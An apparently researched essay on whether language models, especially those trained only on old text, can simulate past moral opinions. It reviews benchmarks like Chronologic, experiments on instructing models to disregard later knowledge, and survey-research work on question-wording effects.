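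One passage from 1913 discusses film projection and then turns to the use of "cold light" in photography. GPT-4o continued the passage with the claim that cold light "has revolutionized the approach to capturing images under varying light conditions". GPT-1914 continued it with advice about collodion, gelatine plates and the right temperature for developing. The advice doesn't form a workable procedure, but it sounds like a photography manual of the time.

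Because people are poor at dating short passages, the team trained a separate model to do it, using American texts from 1810 to 2009. They compared the estimated dates of the continuations with those of real passages using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. GPT-1914 scored 0.006. GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with twenty, so the extra examples did not help. Most of GPT-4o's continuations looked like twenty-first-century prose.

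Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on chosen examples) worked far better by this measure. After being fine-tuned on about 2,000 pairs of passages and continuations, the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.002, as close to the real books as GPT-1914 was. But a model that only estimates dates can miss an anachronistic opinion in period prose, so the team turned to human readers.

They chose 250 passages from the same decade on subjects that people now understand differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on beriberi, which doctors then often blamed on a fungus and now attribute to poor nutrition. Another, from 1913, imagined sunrise on the moon as full of color, because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. The team wrote a short question that each passage might answer, then put the questions to GPT-4o, to GPT-4o-mini, and to versions of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned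 on the other passages.

Three experts first judged whether each answer could plausibly have come from a writer in 1914. They accepted 48 percent of the answers from GPT-4o-mini, 64 percent from GPT-4o and 80 percent from the fine-tuned versions. But they found the task hard and often had to look things up. They agreed 79 percent of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. One question they struggled with was "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" Anyone who checks a model's moral verdicts by reading them would face the same difficulty.

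The second test was easier to interpret. A new group of experts saw four unlabeled answers to each question, three from models and one from the period, and tried to pick the real one.

| Source of the answer | Times chosen as the real one | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Text from 1905–1914 | 83 | 56% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | 45 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 4% |

Random guessing would have found the real passage 25 percent of the time. The readers did much better, but the fine-tuned model still fooled them in nearly a third of cases. The two ordinary models rarely fooled anyone. Depending on the model, up to 20 percent of answers contained disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which no writer in 1914 could have written.

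Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens tentatively concluded that reliable simulation may require training on period prose from the start. Their human tests show that prompting and light fine-tuning fall short, but not that such training is necessary, because the readers never judged anything by GPT-1914. It is unknown whether a cutoff model would have fooled more readers, and GPT-1914 might have done poorly simply because its arguments wander.

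### Telling a model to forget

A disclaimer about what people in 1914 didn't know is a clumsy attempt to follow an instruction. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether models can obey an instruction to disregard everything after a date in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* Their prompts stated that the model's memory ended on December 31 of a certain year and that it must assume it had learned nothing later. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B on three sets of questions, 1,667 in all.

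| What the model had to disregard | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that later changed | Who is president of the United States, as of 2022 | 82.5% |
| A newer meaning of a word | What "TikTok" means, as of about 2010 | 70.0% |
| A later event that the question doesn't mention | The year of the Tokyo Olympics, as of 2018 | 19.2% |

In the last example, someone in 2018 would have said 2020, the year planned at the time. A model that answers 2021 is using its knowledge of the pandemic, even though nothing in the question is about disease. The measure of success was fairly generous. For facts and events, the model only had to change its answer after receiving the instruction, and for words, its definition only had to move closer to the older meaning.

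Moral questions probably resemble the Olympics question more than the one about the president. In 1930 many American states had laws for sterilizing people whom officials called feeble-minded. Asking whether such laws are right doesn't require mentioning any later event, but Nazi Germany's use of the same idea has affected most writing about it since. A present-day model told to answer as if it were 1930 might avoid mentioning the Nazis and still condemn the laws because of them. This is an inference, since the tests covered facts, definitions and predictions.

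Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did much better on the hardest set. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70 percent of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 50 percent, compared with 12 to 20 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. These results do not establish that more reasoning about the date is all a model needs.

In a follow-up, *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) added "Let's think step by step" to the instruction, and GPT-4o's rate of correct answers on the hardest set fell from 50.5 to 25.1 percent. They suspect that the reasoning brought up the events the model was supposed to ignore. The rate rose to 66.4 percent when the instruction instead had GPT-4o first restate its cutoff in one sentence and then recall relevant facts with their dates.

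The two papers' figures are not directly comparable. With the same basic instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer 14 percent of the time in the first study and 57 percent in the second. Asai and colleagues had dropped every question that any of their models got wrong without the instruction, which probably explains much of the difference. For example, if a model already says the Tokyo Olympics took place in 2020, there is no correct answer for the instruction to change.

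In another, simpler task, the prompt gave Llama-3.3-70B a current year earlier than a named war, battle or other event and asked whether the event had ever occurred. With the basic instruction, the model still answered yes 28 percent of the time. The best combination of prompts reduced this to about 10 percent, so prompting doesn't fully work even when the question names exactly what the model has to disregard.

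### How *Chronologic* sets and marks a question

People in 1876 disagreed with each other, so a good imitation has to get the speaker right as well as the date. The studies so far treat the past as the present with some knowledge removed. *Chronologic*, by a larger team that includes Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, tests whether models get both the speaker and the date right, using 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930.

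The team started with a random selection from Harvard's digitized books and rejected famous authors, whose words a commercial model might have memorized. To include neglected perspectives, they then added books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English-language books from cities such as Bombay, Peking and Tokyo. About two-fifths of the questions are *cloze* questions, which ask for a missing phrase or sentence. Nearly a third ask the model to write a short passage or a line of dialogue, and the rest test knowledge and inference.

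Every question comes with a context frame. For the question about Macaulay and Western education in India, the frame names Basu's history, and the model must give Basu's likely response. The correct answer is a passage from that book. The British commission's account is also a real opinion from the century the benchmark covers, but it counts as wrong because it isn't Basu's.

The team marks answers in two ways. In likelihood scoring, it calculates the probability a model assigns to each listed answer and checks whether the model favors the real one. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide. In free generation, the model writes its own answer, and a present-day model from Anthropic's Claude family compares it with the real one.

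For 346 of the harder questions, the judge gives partial credit through a series of contests. One such question comes from a discussion of coastal defense by a US Army engineer in 1861, and asks whether rifled guns will replace all smooth-bore guns. The judge compares the model's answer with each of the listed answers in turn and picks whichever fits the context better. A Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings, turns the results into a strength θ for each answer:

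*p*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

Here *p*(A beats B) is the probability that the judge prefers answer A to answer B. If the strengths are equal, the probability is one half.

GPT-4o answered that both kinds of gun would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". This answer beat two real texts from the wrong context, dated 1864 and 1873, but lost to two answers by newer models. The team doesn't record the judge's reasons, but suspects that the phrase implied too much confidence about the future of rifled guns. The answer's strength was −1.65, compared with 1.40 and 4.33 for the two real passages. On the final scale, where an average real passage scores 90 out of 100, GPT-4o got about 16.

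To check the scoring system, six people ranked 90 pairs of answers, with two people assigned to each pair. They agreed with the system 69 percent of the time and with each other 67 percent. The agreement looks low partly because the team deliberately chose many close pairs. It also means the scores describe what present-day readers find convincing, and those readers often disagree.

### Different winners

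Talkie scores best under one scoring method and badly under the other. The scores below are out of 100. For likelihood scoring, each score is the percentage of questions on which the model favored the right answer.

| Method and model | Cloze | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood: talkie, base | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Likelihood: talkie, chat | 37.4 | 23.8 | 25.1 |
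| Likelihood: talkie's modern twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Free generation: talkie, base | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 |
| Free generation: talkie, chat | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| Free generation: GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| Free generation: GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| Free generation: GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Talkie's base model scored more than twice as high as its modern twin on cloze questions and nearly twice as high on writing in context, so training on old text clearly helped. But the base model favored the right answer on only a quarter of the writing questions, even though each had only a handful of answers to choose from.

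Some present-day models did worse than random guessing on the longer answers. *Chronologic* explains that the style of a long answer can determine its probability, so these models may assign a higher probability to a wrong answer in modern prose than to a right one in old prose. Likelihood scores used to compare moral verdicts may also reflect style more than content unless the favorable and unfavorable answers are written in matching styles.

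Chat training hardly changed talkie's likelihood scores on cloze and writing questions, but its knowledge score fell from 44.0 to 25.1. The team doesn't explain the drop. This comparison is one of the few published measurements of how chat training changes the probabilities a cutoff model assigns to answers.

Talkie does poorly in free generation partly because it has trouble with the task. The chat version scored 6.3 on cloze questions, which require it to read a passage, find a gap and fill it. On writing in context, it did much worse than the newest models and better than GPT-4o, though its lead over GPT-4o is too small to be conclusive. By the team's rule of thumb, each ten points of difference adds five percentage points to the chance that a reader prefers the stronger model's answer. GPT-6 Astra's lead of 38.5 points would mean that readers prefer its answer to talkie's about 69 percent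 of the time.

The team measured style separately, with a program that estimates when a text was written. It placed GPT-6 Astra's answers about four years from the target on average, and those of talkie's chat version about thirteen years too late. In Breen's test, talkie tended to name a year well before its cutoff, so the year a model gives can evidently differ from the period its prose resembles.

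A second program tried to distinguish human writing of the period from machine-written imitations. A score of 100 would mean that a model's answers were indistinguishable from real passages. Talkie's chat version scored 32.1 and GPT-6 Astra 23.7. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on period text scored 88.4, but the team advises against giving the measure much weight because fine-tuning seems to raise scores so easily. The program was trained on imitations by several models, including talkie, so talkie's low score suggests that a model can sound artificial even if nearly all its training text is old.

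### Changing the context or the wording

*Chronologic* includes the closest thing to a controlled test of how framing affects an answer about the past. The team shuffled the context frames so that GPT-5.4 received each question unchanged but with another question's frame. Its score fell from 89.9 to 83.7 on cloze questions, from 93.1 to 85.9 on knowledge and inference, and from 68.0 to 54.3 on writing in context. The 13.7-point drop in the writing score exceeds the 11-point gap that the team requires to treat a difference in writing scores as significant.

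The result shows that GPT-5.4 used the frames, and that they mattered most where the right answer depends on who is speaking. How much a correct frame helps is less clear, because a shuffled frame removes the right context and adds a wrong one. For example, a question about coastal guns might be paired with a request for a fashion magazine's views. A run without any frame would separate these effects, but the team doesn't report one.

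The experiment varied the context but not how modern the wording was. The questions stayed the same, and both they and the frames were in present-day English. "How central was Thomas Babington Macaulay to the emergence of Western education in India?" sounds like an essay question from a university course today. GPT-5.4, a present-day model, was trained on many such questions. Talkie was trained on very few, and some of its low marks in free generation may come from how the team phrased the prompts.

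Luo and colleagues came closer to testing the wording itself in cutoff models. They used HellaSwag, a test in which a model reads about an everyday situation and chooses the most sensible of four continuations. They removed the questions that needed modern knowledge, leaving subjects such as cooking, fishing and family life. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the rest in older prose, so that "baking cookies", for example, became "baking biscuits at the hearth". This produced 2,048 usable questions.

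| Model | Present-day wording | Older wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL (present-day text) | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B (present-day text) | 66.2% | 54.0% |

All the changes except talkie's were statistically significant. The rewriting can't simply have made the questions easier, because then the two models trained on present-day text should have improved too. Unfamiliar wording seems to lower a model's accuracy somewhat even on timeless subjects, and present-day wording seems to be unfamiliar to GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM. Talkie may have been less affected because it is larger or because its training text runs to 1930, but nobody has tested either explanation.

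The models were choosing sensible continuations, not giving moral verdicts, so the test shows that wording can affect how well they do but not whether it pulls a judgment toward the present. Claude also changed the setting and the listed answers along with the wording, so the results can't be attributed to any one change. The older wording was a present-day model's attempt at old prose, and may have been pastiche.

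### Too old or too modern

The *Chronologic* team read the newest models' answers and found that the models exaggerated whatever separates old prose from present-day norms. The models had characters in nineteenth-century novels say "thee" and "thou" where a real novelist would have written "you". The team calls this "Wardour Street" language, after a London street once known for imitation antiques. The models also made female characters exaggeratedly pious.

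The team made these observations by reading the answers and gives no count of how often each fault occurred. For moral questions, exaggerated piety is a more serious fault than a misplaced "thou" because it changes what a character believes. A model that overstates how much the past differed from the present may make people in 1930 sound harsher toward working wives or divorced women than they were. A researcher would then overestimate how much morals have changed. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens with moral verdicts.

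The opposite fault, present-day wording, is harder to notice. A medical textbook of 1888 explains the circulation of the blood with the words "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." A present-day model wrote, "The primary driver of blood flow is the heart's contraction and relaxation." Every word in the second sentence existed in 1888, but the phrase "primary driver" was rare before 1960. The two sentences also make slightly different claims, because only "real cause" implies that there is a single cause.

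A moral judgment can change in the same way. A preacher in 1890 might have called gambling a sin, and a model imitating him might write that gambling poses a grave danger to families. A researcher who recorded only whether each answer approved of gambling would see no difference, since both condemn it. But the model's answer objects to the harm gambling does, and the preacher might have condemned it even if it harmed nobody.

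The prompt can encourage exaggeration. *Chronologic* warns that asking for a "Victorian" perspective will produce stilted references to propriety, which is one reason its frames specify a date and a kind of writer. The paper doesn't compare the two kinds of request, so it is unclear how much pastiche a specific frame prevents, but the "thees and thous" appeared even with specific frames.

### Should the model know what came later?

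People who build cutoff models think a model should never acquire the later knowledge. The forgetting experiments so far support Göttlich and colleagues' view that prompting can't fully remove hindsight. Luo and colleagues add that removing later facts isn't enough, because present-day influence survives in the choice of words, as in the sentence about blood flow. The word-prediction tests by Fittschen and colleagues also favored models trained from scratch on one period.

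Yakura and colleagues also argue that when a model's ignorance of later events comes from its training, researchers can document the training text and test the model for leaks, whereas with role-play they have only the model's performance as evidence. But the team concedes that no available model differs from a cutoff model only in its cutoff. Even talkie's modern twin was trained on web pages, while talkie was trained on print, so their training texts differ in kind as well as date.

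The *Chronologic* team's scores give some support to their alternative, an informed model that criticizes its own work. On writing in context, OpenAI's models improved from 26.0 for GPT-4o in 2024 to 44.0 for GPT-4.1 in 2025 and 71.7 for GPT-5.6 in 2026, although the company probably wasn't trying to improve at this task.

The team also tested whether models could recognize their own failures. They took answers that had earned less than half marks and had the model that wrote each one choose between it and the real passage. The reasoning models chose the real passage 71 to 84 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

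In a more informal trial, Claude Opus 5 received four sentences about sleeves: two from an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s, a much older British one, and one written by a machine. It correctly identified the British and machine-written sentences. Its explanation was that the machine-written sentence described a sleeve at length without naming a fabric or a style, whereas a real fashion writer would have named one so that readers knew what to ask for.

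This is impressive, but it doesn't yet show that self-criticism would improve the answers. The models compared their work with an authentic passage, which a model revising a draft normally doesn't have. The team doesn't report having any model revise its answers and then scoring the revisions. The forgetting experiments also suggest that the kind of reflection matters, since GPT-4o did worse when told to think step by step and better when it first restated the cutoff.

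Which kind of model is better depends partly on its use. A classroom conversation may need only one believable answer, and the newest present-day models are much closer to providing one than talkie is. A researcher who wants evidence of how people judged something needs to know where the judgment in an answer came from. If an informed model's answer is that writers in 1930 disapproved of working wives, it may be repeating a historian's conclusion from 1990. That conclusion may well be right, but repeating it adds no independent evidence.

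A cutoff model's verdicts come from surviving documents of the period and earlier, so it can't repeat a historian who wrote after its cutoff date unless that text leaked into its training data. This makes it the better choice for measurement in principle, even though it writes less convincingly. In practice, talkie's likelihood scores are still low, and *Chronologic* doesn't score moral questions separately, so nobody knows whether talkie's verdicts are more accurate than its other answers.

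## What survey research shows about asking across decades

No poll from 1930 exists to check talkie's verdicts against, but pollsters have had a similar problem with wording when questioning living people. As they track opinion over decades, the wording of their questions becomes dated. They have also tested how different wordings affect answers, often on thousands of people.

### Keeping the words or changing them

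Tom W. Smith, a director of the General Social Survey, stated pollsters' basic rule as a law in *The Laws of Studying Societal Change* (2005): "The way to measure change is not to change the measure." He credits the law to no earlier author. If a survey rewords a question and the answers then change, nobody can tell whether people changed their minds or reacted to the new words.

Pollsters have often broken the rule. Between 1936 and 1972 they asked Americans ten times whether they would vote for a woman for president, using five different wordings. Smith also gives a case in which only the coding changed. Answers to an open question in Detroit seemed to have shifted greatly between 1955 and 1971, but the differences disappeared when the 1971 coders recoded the 1955 answers. A researcher who sorts a model's free replies into approving and disapproving could create an apparent shift in the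 same way.

Keeping a question's wording the same can also cause problems, because people may come to understand it differently. In 1954 Gallup asked which American city had "the gayest night life", and San Francisco came fifth. People today would take "gayest" to refer to sexual orientation. In 1946 Americans understood a question about "another war" within ten years to mean one like the Second World War. After fighting broke out in Korea in 1950, that was no longer clear, even though the dictionary definitions of the words had not changed, so pollsters changed the phrase to "world war".

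Under Smith's second law, pollsters should therefore change a question when the same wording no longer measures the same thing. But he thinks they will seldom need to if they choose standard words and avoid slang. He was writing about American surveys, whose oldest questions date from the 1930s. Talkie's training text is older, and much of its vocabulary for sex, race and work has since changed.

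A researcher who gives talkie and a present-day model the same sentence may be asking them two different questions. Rewriting the sentence for each period avoids this, but any difference between the answers could then come from the rewriting.

### Two wordings for two halves of a sample

To measure how much wording matters, pollsters run split-ballot experiments, in which they divide a sample at random and give each half a different version of the question. Because the split is random, the halves should hold much the same opinions, so a large difference between their answers must come from the wording.

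The best-known example is a test Donald Rugg published in 1941, which compared two questions about public speeches against democracy. Half the sample was asked whether the United States should "allow" such speeches, and the other half was asked whether it should "forbid" them. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* gives Rugg's figures and those from two later American tests in the General Social Survey.

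| Subject | Would not allow it | Would forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches against democracy (published 1941) | 75% | 54% |
| Marriage between blacks and whites (1989) | 32% | 19% |
| A speech by an admitted communist (1989) | 35% | 34% |

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the comparison in the 1970s, and others did so in West Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) describes a meta-analysis by Holleman that found a large effect on average. The effect varied so much between questions, however, that some studies would find no effect or one in the opposite direction.

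In *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, Hippler and Schwarz report four experiments with 1,008 German adults and attribute the gap to people who don't much care about the subject. These people said no to both the "forbid" and the "allow" question because they wanted neither to forbid the thing nor to approve of it. In *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, Holleman argues that the verb affects how people translate similar attitudes into yes or no. On either account, the wording can change the number of yes and no answers without changing anyone's opinion.

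An even larger gap appeared in 1984, when the General Social Survey asked some people about spending on "welfare" and others about spending on "assistance to the poor". Smith's *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* reports that about 25 percent said the country spent too little on welfare, while 64 percent said it spent too little on assistance to the poor. Smith tested whether "welfare" was a code word for race and found that answers to both versions were about equally related to racial attitudes. "Welfare" seemed instead to bring to mind waste and bureaucracy.

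The survey kept asking both versions of the question. *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (Smith, 2006) reports results from 15 rounds with about 29,300 people. The gap between the two versions averaged 43.7 points and never fell below 38.

This result makes old questions hard to update. Pollsters in the 1930s asked about "relief", which someone today might replace with either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor". Both are reasonable translations, but Americans answer them so differently that the choice between them could affect the answers more than fifty years of real change in opinion.

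A researcher also could not repeat the experiment on talkie by copying the original wording. Smith checked nine dictionaries and found that they dated "welfare" in the sense of aid to the disadvantaged only from 1904, and did not record the sense of relief payments until the mid-1960s. Talkie might respond to "spending on welfare" as if it meant spending on people's general well-being.

Earlier questions can also affect answers to later ones. In 1997 Gallup asked half of a sample whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and then asked the same about Al Gore, and it reversed the order for the other half. Kang (2026) reports in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* that 68 percent called Gore honest and trustworthy when he came first and 60 percent when he came second, while Clinton's share rose from 50 percent to 57. A researcher who asks a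 model a dozen moral questions in one conversation could meet the same problem.

Pollsters have found no general way to predict these effects. Kamoen and colleagues ran twelve experiments in Dutch, with about 200 people in each, and tested thirteen pairs of opposite adjectives in questions about a text. Only five pairs produced an effect that held across the studies. People rated a text 0.59 points more personal, on a scale of about seven points, when asked how impersonal it was than when asked how personal it was. But this effect varied between studies with a standard deviation of 0.81, so another study could easily have found no effect.

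### Dated words in long-running surveys

Until the late 1960s, American surveys about race almost always used the word "Negroes". Within a few years they had switched to "Blacks", and in the late 1980s some changed again, to "African Americans". Smith describes both changes in his 2005 essay but gives no figure for how they affected the answers. The General Social Survey was still asking about "improving the condition of blacks" in 2004. Before replacing its question about people's own race after the 2000 census, it ran a split-ballot test of the old and new versions.

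The survey published much fuller results for a phrase about crime. Since 1973 it had asked whether the country spent too much or too little on "halting the rising crime rate", although the rate was often not rising. In 1984 it began testing "law enforcement" as an alternative, using it with a random third of the sample that year and with half from 1985. In 1984, the share who wanted more spending was 12.8 points higher with the old phrase. In 2004 it was only 4.6 points higher.

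The two phrases had not changed, so people must have begun responding to them differently. Smith suggests that more people had noticed that crime wasn't rising, or that "law enforcement" had come to sound more attractive, but says there is no easy way to test this. Unlike the new phrase, the old one also implies that crime is rising, so the gap between them doesn't measure datedness alone.

Three of the experiment's eleven questions, including the one on crime, had wording effects that changed measurably over the twenty years. The other eight showed no significant change. This supports Smith's view that the meaning of ordinary survey language is fairly stable, at least over two decades.

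### Measuring the same thing in both groups

Survey researchers call the underlying requirement *measurement invariance*. Two people with the same attitude should be equally likely to give each answer, whichever group they belong to:

*p*(answer | attitude, group) = *p*(answer | attitude)

The left side is the probability of an answer for someone with a given attitude in a given group. The right side is the probability given the attitude alone. If the two are equal, then once you know someone's attitude, knowing that they lived in 1930 doesn't help you predict their answer.

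Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 percent of people in both 1930 and 2026 approve of wives working for pay, and a survey in each year asks whether a wife should have "a career". In 2026, everyone who approves of paid work says yes. In 1930, a quarter of those who approve say no because they think a career means neglecting the home. The share answering yes therefore rises from 30 to 40 percent, although approval of paid work has not changed.

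Survey answers can change for several reasons. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* discusses this for workplace questionnaires, one of which asks people to rate from 1 to 5 how far their colleagues offer each other new ideas. The average may rise because colleagues offer more ideas, because people use the numbers differently, or because they now mean something else by "new ideas". Moral verdicts are ambiguous in the same way. A writer who called an act "improper" in 1880 may have been condemning it more severely than someone who uses the word today. A question about "sexual orientation" raises a further problem, because the concept itself is newer.

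Researchers usually test for invariance by asking several questions about the same subject. If people who approve of working wives also tend to approve of women in politics, but only in one of two groups, at least one of the questions may mean different things to the two groups. Yakura and colleagues couldn't run this test in their talkie study because they used only one sentence for each subject.

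Matching real people's average answers is not enough to show that a model simulates them well. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work in which samples of simulated people gave the same average answers as real ones, but their answers varied too little and were related to each other in different ways.

It is also unclear what the attitude in the formula would be for a cutoff model. A person has an opinion about working wives before a pollster asks. The closest equivalent for talkie is the mix of opinions in its training text. A period wording and a present-day wording measure the same thing only if both elicit opinions from that mix in the same proportions.

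### How far language models' answers move

Early studies found that models' survey answers depended heavily on the layout of the question. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models questions from the American Community Survey, a Census Bureau questionnaire. The models more often chose options in certain positions or with certain labels, such as the letter A. When the team shuffled the options to cancel out this bias, the answers were close to random, whatever the model's size or training text.

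*The Generation Gap* (2024) tried eight prompts on 249 questions from the World Values Survey, which compares attitudes across countries. The answers were inconsistent on 56.3 percent of the questions. Much of the inconsistency was mild, since at least six of the eight prompts produced the same answer on 68.1 percent of them.

More recent work still finds such effects. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) asked models World Values Survey questions altered in ten ways. Kang reports that the study covers 18 models and 334,800 simulated interviews, and that almost all the models leaned toward the options listed last. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the order of the options moved a small model's average answer by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale.

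Models can also react to details that people would hardly notice. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that answers sometimes depended on whether "God" was capitalized or whether the spelling was British or American. Models also chose "somewhat important" more often than "moderately important" and seldom chose "rather important", whatever the question. A model trained on old text might favor different phrases, so the wording of the answer options needs as much attention as the wording of the question.

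How a researcher collects the answer also affects it. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a model gave smoother distributions when it could name any number from 0 to 100 than when it had to pick a multiple of ten, though its average was too low in both cases. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) describes earlier work in which telling a model to "take a clear stance" changed the option it chose.

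Answers also vary when the same respondent is asked the same question again. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) asked simulated respondents the same questions twice. With one model, respondents simulated by standard methods switched sides 14.9 to 18.1 percent of the time, compared with 8.1 percent for real people asked again ten days later. With another model, most kinds of simulated respondent switched less often than real people.

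A model's answers can also vary too little to show an effect of wording. Kang tested pairs of questions in both orders on a model with four billion parameters, and measured the probability it gave to each of two answers. For 17 of 18 pairs, the model put nearly all its probability on one answer. A change of wording could therefore make it favor that answer somewhat less without any visible effect. Swapping the labels on the answers changed several results, and Kang concludes that researchers should check that such probabilities are spread out enough before treating them as a distribution of opinion. Talkie's base version may be less one-sided, because it has had no chat training, but nobody seems to have checked.

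Some recent models are steadier when asked again, at least in their average scores. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight current models a questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Each model took it ten times, and its scores varied little. But each score combines at least five statements, so changes in single answers can cancel out, which can't happen in a study that uses one sentence for each moral subject.

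Steady answers can still come from chat training. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also gave the questionnaire to two versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The base version scored within the human range on three of the four beliefs, and the chat-trained version scored significantly lower on those three.

### Any new wording and modern wording

All of these studies used present-day wording. They compared one modern phrasing with another, reordered the answer options or repeated the question, and most used models trained on recent text. They show that wording affects models' answers, but they cannot show whether modern wording shifts the verdicts of a model trained on older text toward modern views.

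In the experiments on people, "allow" and "forbid" produced a 21-point gap in answers, even though both were ordinary words in 1941. If talkie's answers were disapproving when a question used period wording and approving when it used present-day wording, the cause could likewise be an ordinary wording effect and not the modern language.

Ordinary rewording can shift a verdict in either direction, depending on the words, but if modern wording has an effect of its own, it should shift verdicts toward present-day views on many subjects, including those where people today are stricter than they were in 1930. A researcher who tested only subjects on which opinion has become more tolerant might mistake a general tendency to approve for a pull toward present-day views.

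Averaging over paraphrases won't remove a bias toward the present. *Measuring the Machine* combines 6 to 20 versions of each question, which gives a more stable answer because the quirks of single phrasings partly cancel. But if someone living now writes every version, whatever is modern about that person's language is in all of them, so its effect remains in the average.

### What carries over to a cutoff model

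The split-ballot method works well with language models, and in one respect better than with people. Pollsters need two groups because a person who has just heard about "welfare" will remember it when asked about "assistance to the poor". A researcher can give the same model each version in a new conversation and compare its answers. Those answers still vary between draws, and 25 draws from talkie can't be treated as interviews with 25 people.

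The sizes of these effects don't carry over from people to models. *Probable but Not Valid* describes earlier work which found that models lacked several response biases that people have, and responded to changes in wording that don't affect people's answers. A 43-point gap among Americans is therefore weak evidence of how large a gap to expect from talkie, and a rewording that made no difference to Gallup's respondents might still change a model's answers.

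Before a survey begins, pollsters can also ask a few people to explain a question in their own words, and rewrite it if the explanations differ. Somebody who was twenty in 1930 would now be 116, so this is no longer possible for talkie's period. Simulated respondents are a doubtful substitute even for the present. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a model's predicted averages for new questions had a rank correlation of 0.71 with people's real answers, compared with 0.98 when people answered a different set of questions twice, a year apart. Researchers could check the model's predictions because they could also survey people.

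Long-running surveys connect an old measure to a new one by using both for a while. The General Social Survey classified people's jobs under both the old and the new census scheme from 1988 to 1990 so that researchers could later join the two series. *Is There Real Opinion Change?* notes that some of the survey's questions repeat ones asked in the 1930s, which links those earlier results to the present. Talkie's text stops about five years before national polling began, so it does not overlap with any national polls.

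A model with a later cutoff could provide that overlap. The Ranke-4B family is reported to include models trained on text up to 1946, about ten years into the polling era. Researchers could give such a model the exact questions that Gallup asked in 1936 or 1940, then present-day versions, and see which produced answers closer to the published results. But newspapers printed those results, often with the question beside them, so the model might repeat results from its training text. Polls that no newspaper reported would make a fairer test.

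## Writing period-appropriate prompts and testing their effect

Talkie's training text ends before national polling began, so a researcher asking it whether married women should hold paid jobs can't reuse a pollster's question from the period. But people argued about the matter in print long before 1931, and their wording is the best starting point. Even careful research can't establish how the model will respond to a prompt, so the researcher also needs to try several wordings and compare the answers.

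### From a present-day question to a period one

The first step is to find texts from the period in which people asked each other the question. Debating manuals printed resolutions with arguments for and against, and advice columns printed readers' own accounts of their troubles. Newspapers invited letters on moral subjects, sometimes offering a prize. In 1888 London's *Daily Telegraph* asked its readers "Is Marriage a Failure?" and received about 27,000 replies. For a prompt about wives' employment, Coyle's 1928 book provides the terms "the double salary" and "wage-earning wife".

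The search for period wording may change the question. Much of the argument in the 1920s was about teachers, because many British local authorities and American school boards dismissed women who married. A teacher with a well-paid husband also raised a different question from a laundress whose husband was out of work. If the prompt mentions only "married women", nobody can tell which case the model's answer applies to. This example is therefore limited to salaried posts held by wives whose husbands earn enough for both.

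Next, the researcher checks each important term in collections of dated text, to learn what it meant and how common it was before and after the cutoff. A phrase that is far more common in later text gives more weight to any later documents that have leaked into the model. Parliamentary records are useful for this check because every speech has a date. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change, uses nearly 45 million documents from five parliamentary traditions, dating from 1803 to 2026. But legislators had their own way of speaking, so a word common in an advice column may be rare in these records. Researchers can also search TypewriterLM's training data, which Luo and colleagues released, but for talkie they have to rely on outside collections.

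Word counts don't show what a word meant, so someone also has to read a random sample of the passages that contain it. "Job" is an old word, but in the nineteenth century it often meant a single piece of work or a corrupt bargain. The sample also shows who used a phrase. If nearly every passage with "economic independence" comes from a reformer, a prompt containing that phrase will tend to elicit reformers' opinions from the model.

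The third step is to remove words that imply a verdict. Yakura and colleagues' screening rules exclude openly moral words, but smaller words such as "merely", "still" or "already" can also hint at an answer. One way to check a draft is to ask whether a supporter and an opponent in 1930 would both have accepted it as a fair description of their disagreement.

Then the researcher chooses a form that appears in the model's training data. A model tends to answer a letter to an adviser with practical advice, and a question from a catechism, which teaches doctrine by question and answer, with a statement of duty. Luo and colleagues included 15 dialogues from catechisms and literary works and 15 from parliamentary debates of 1853 to 1864 in one version of TypewriterLM's chat training, so that version has had at least some training on such exchanges. An unfinished sentence suits a base model and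 makes its verdicts easy to count.

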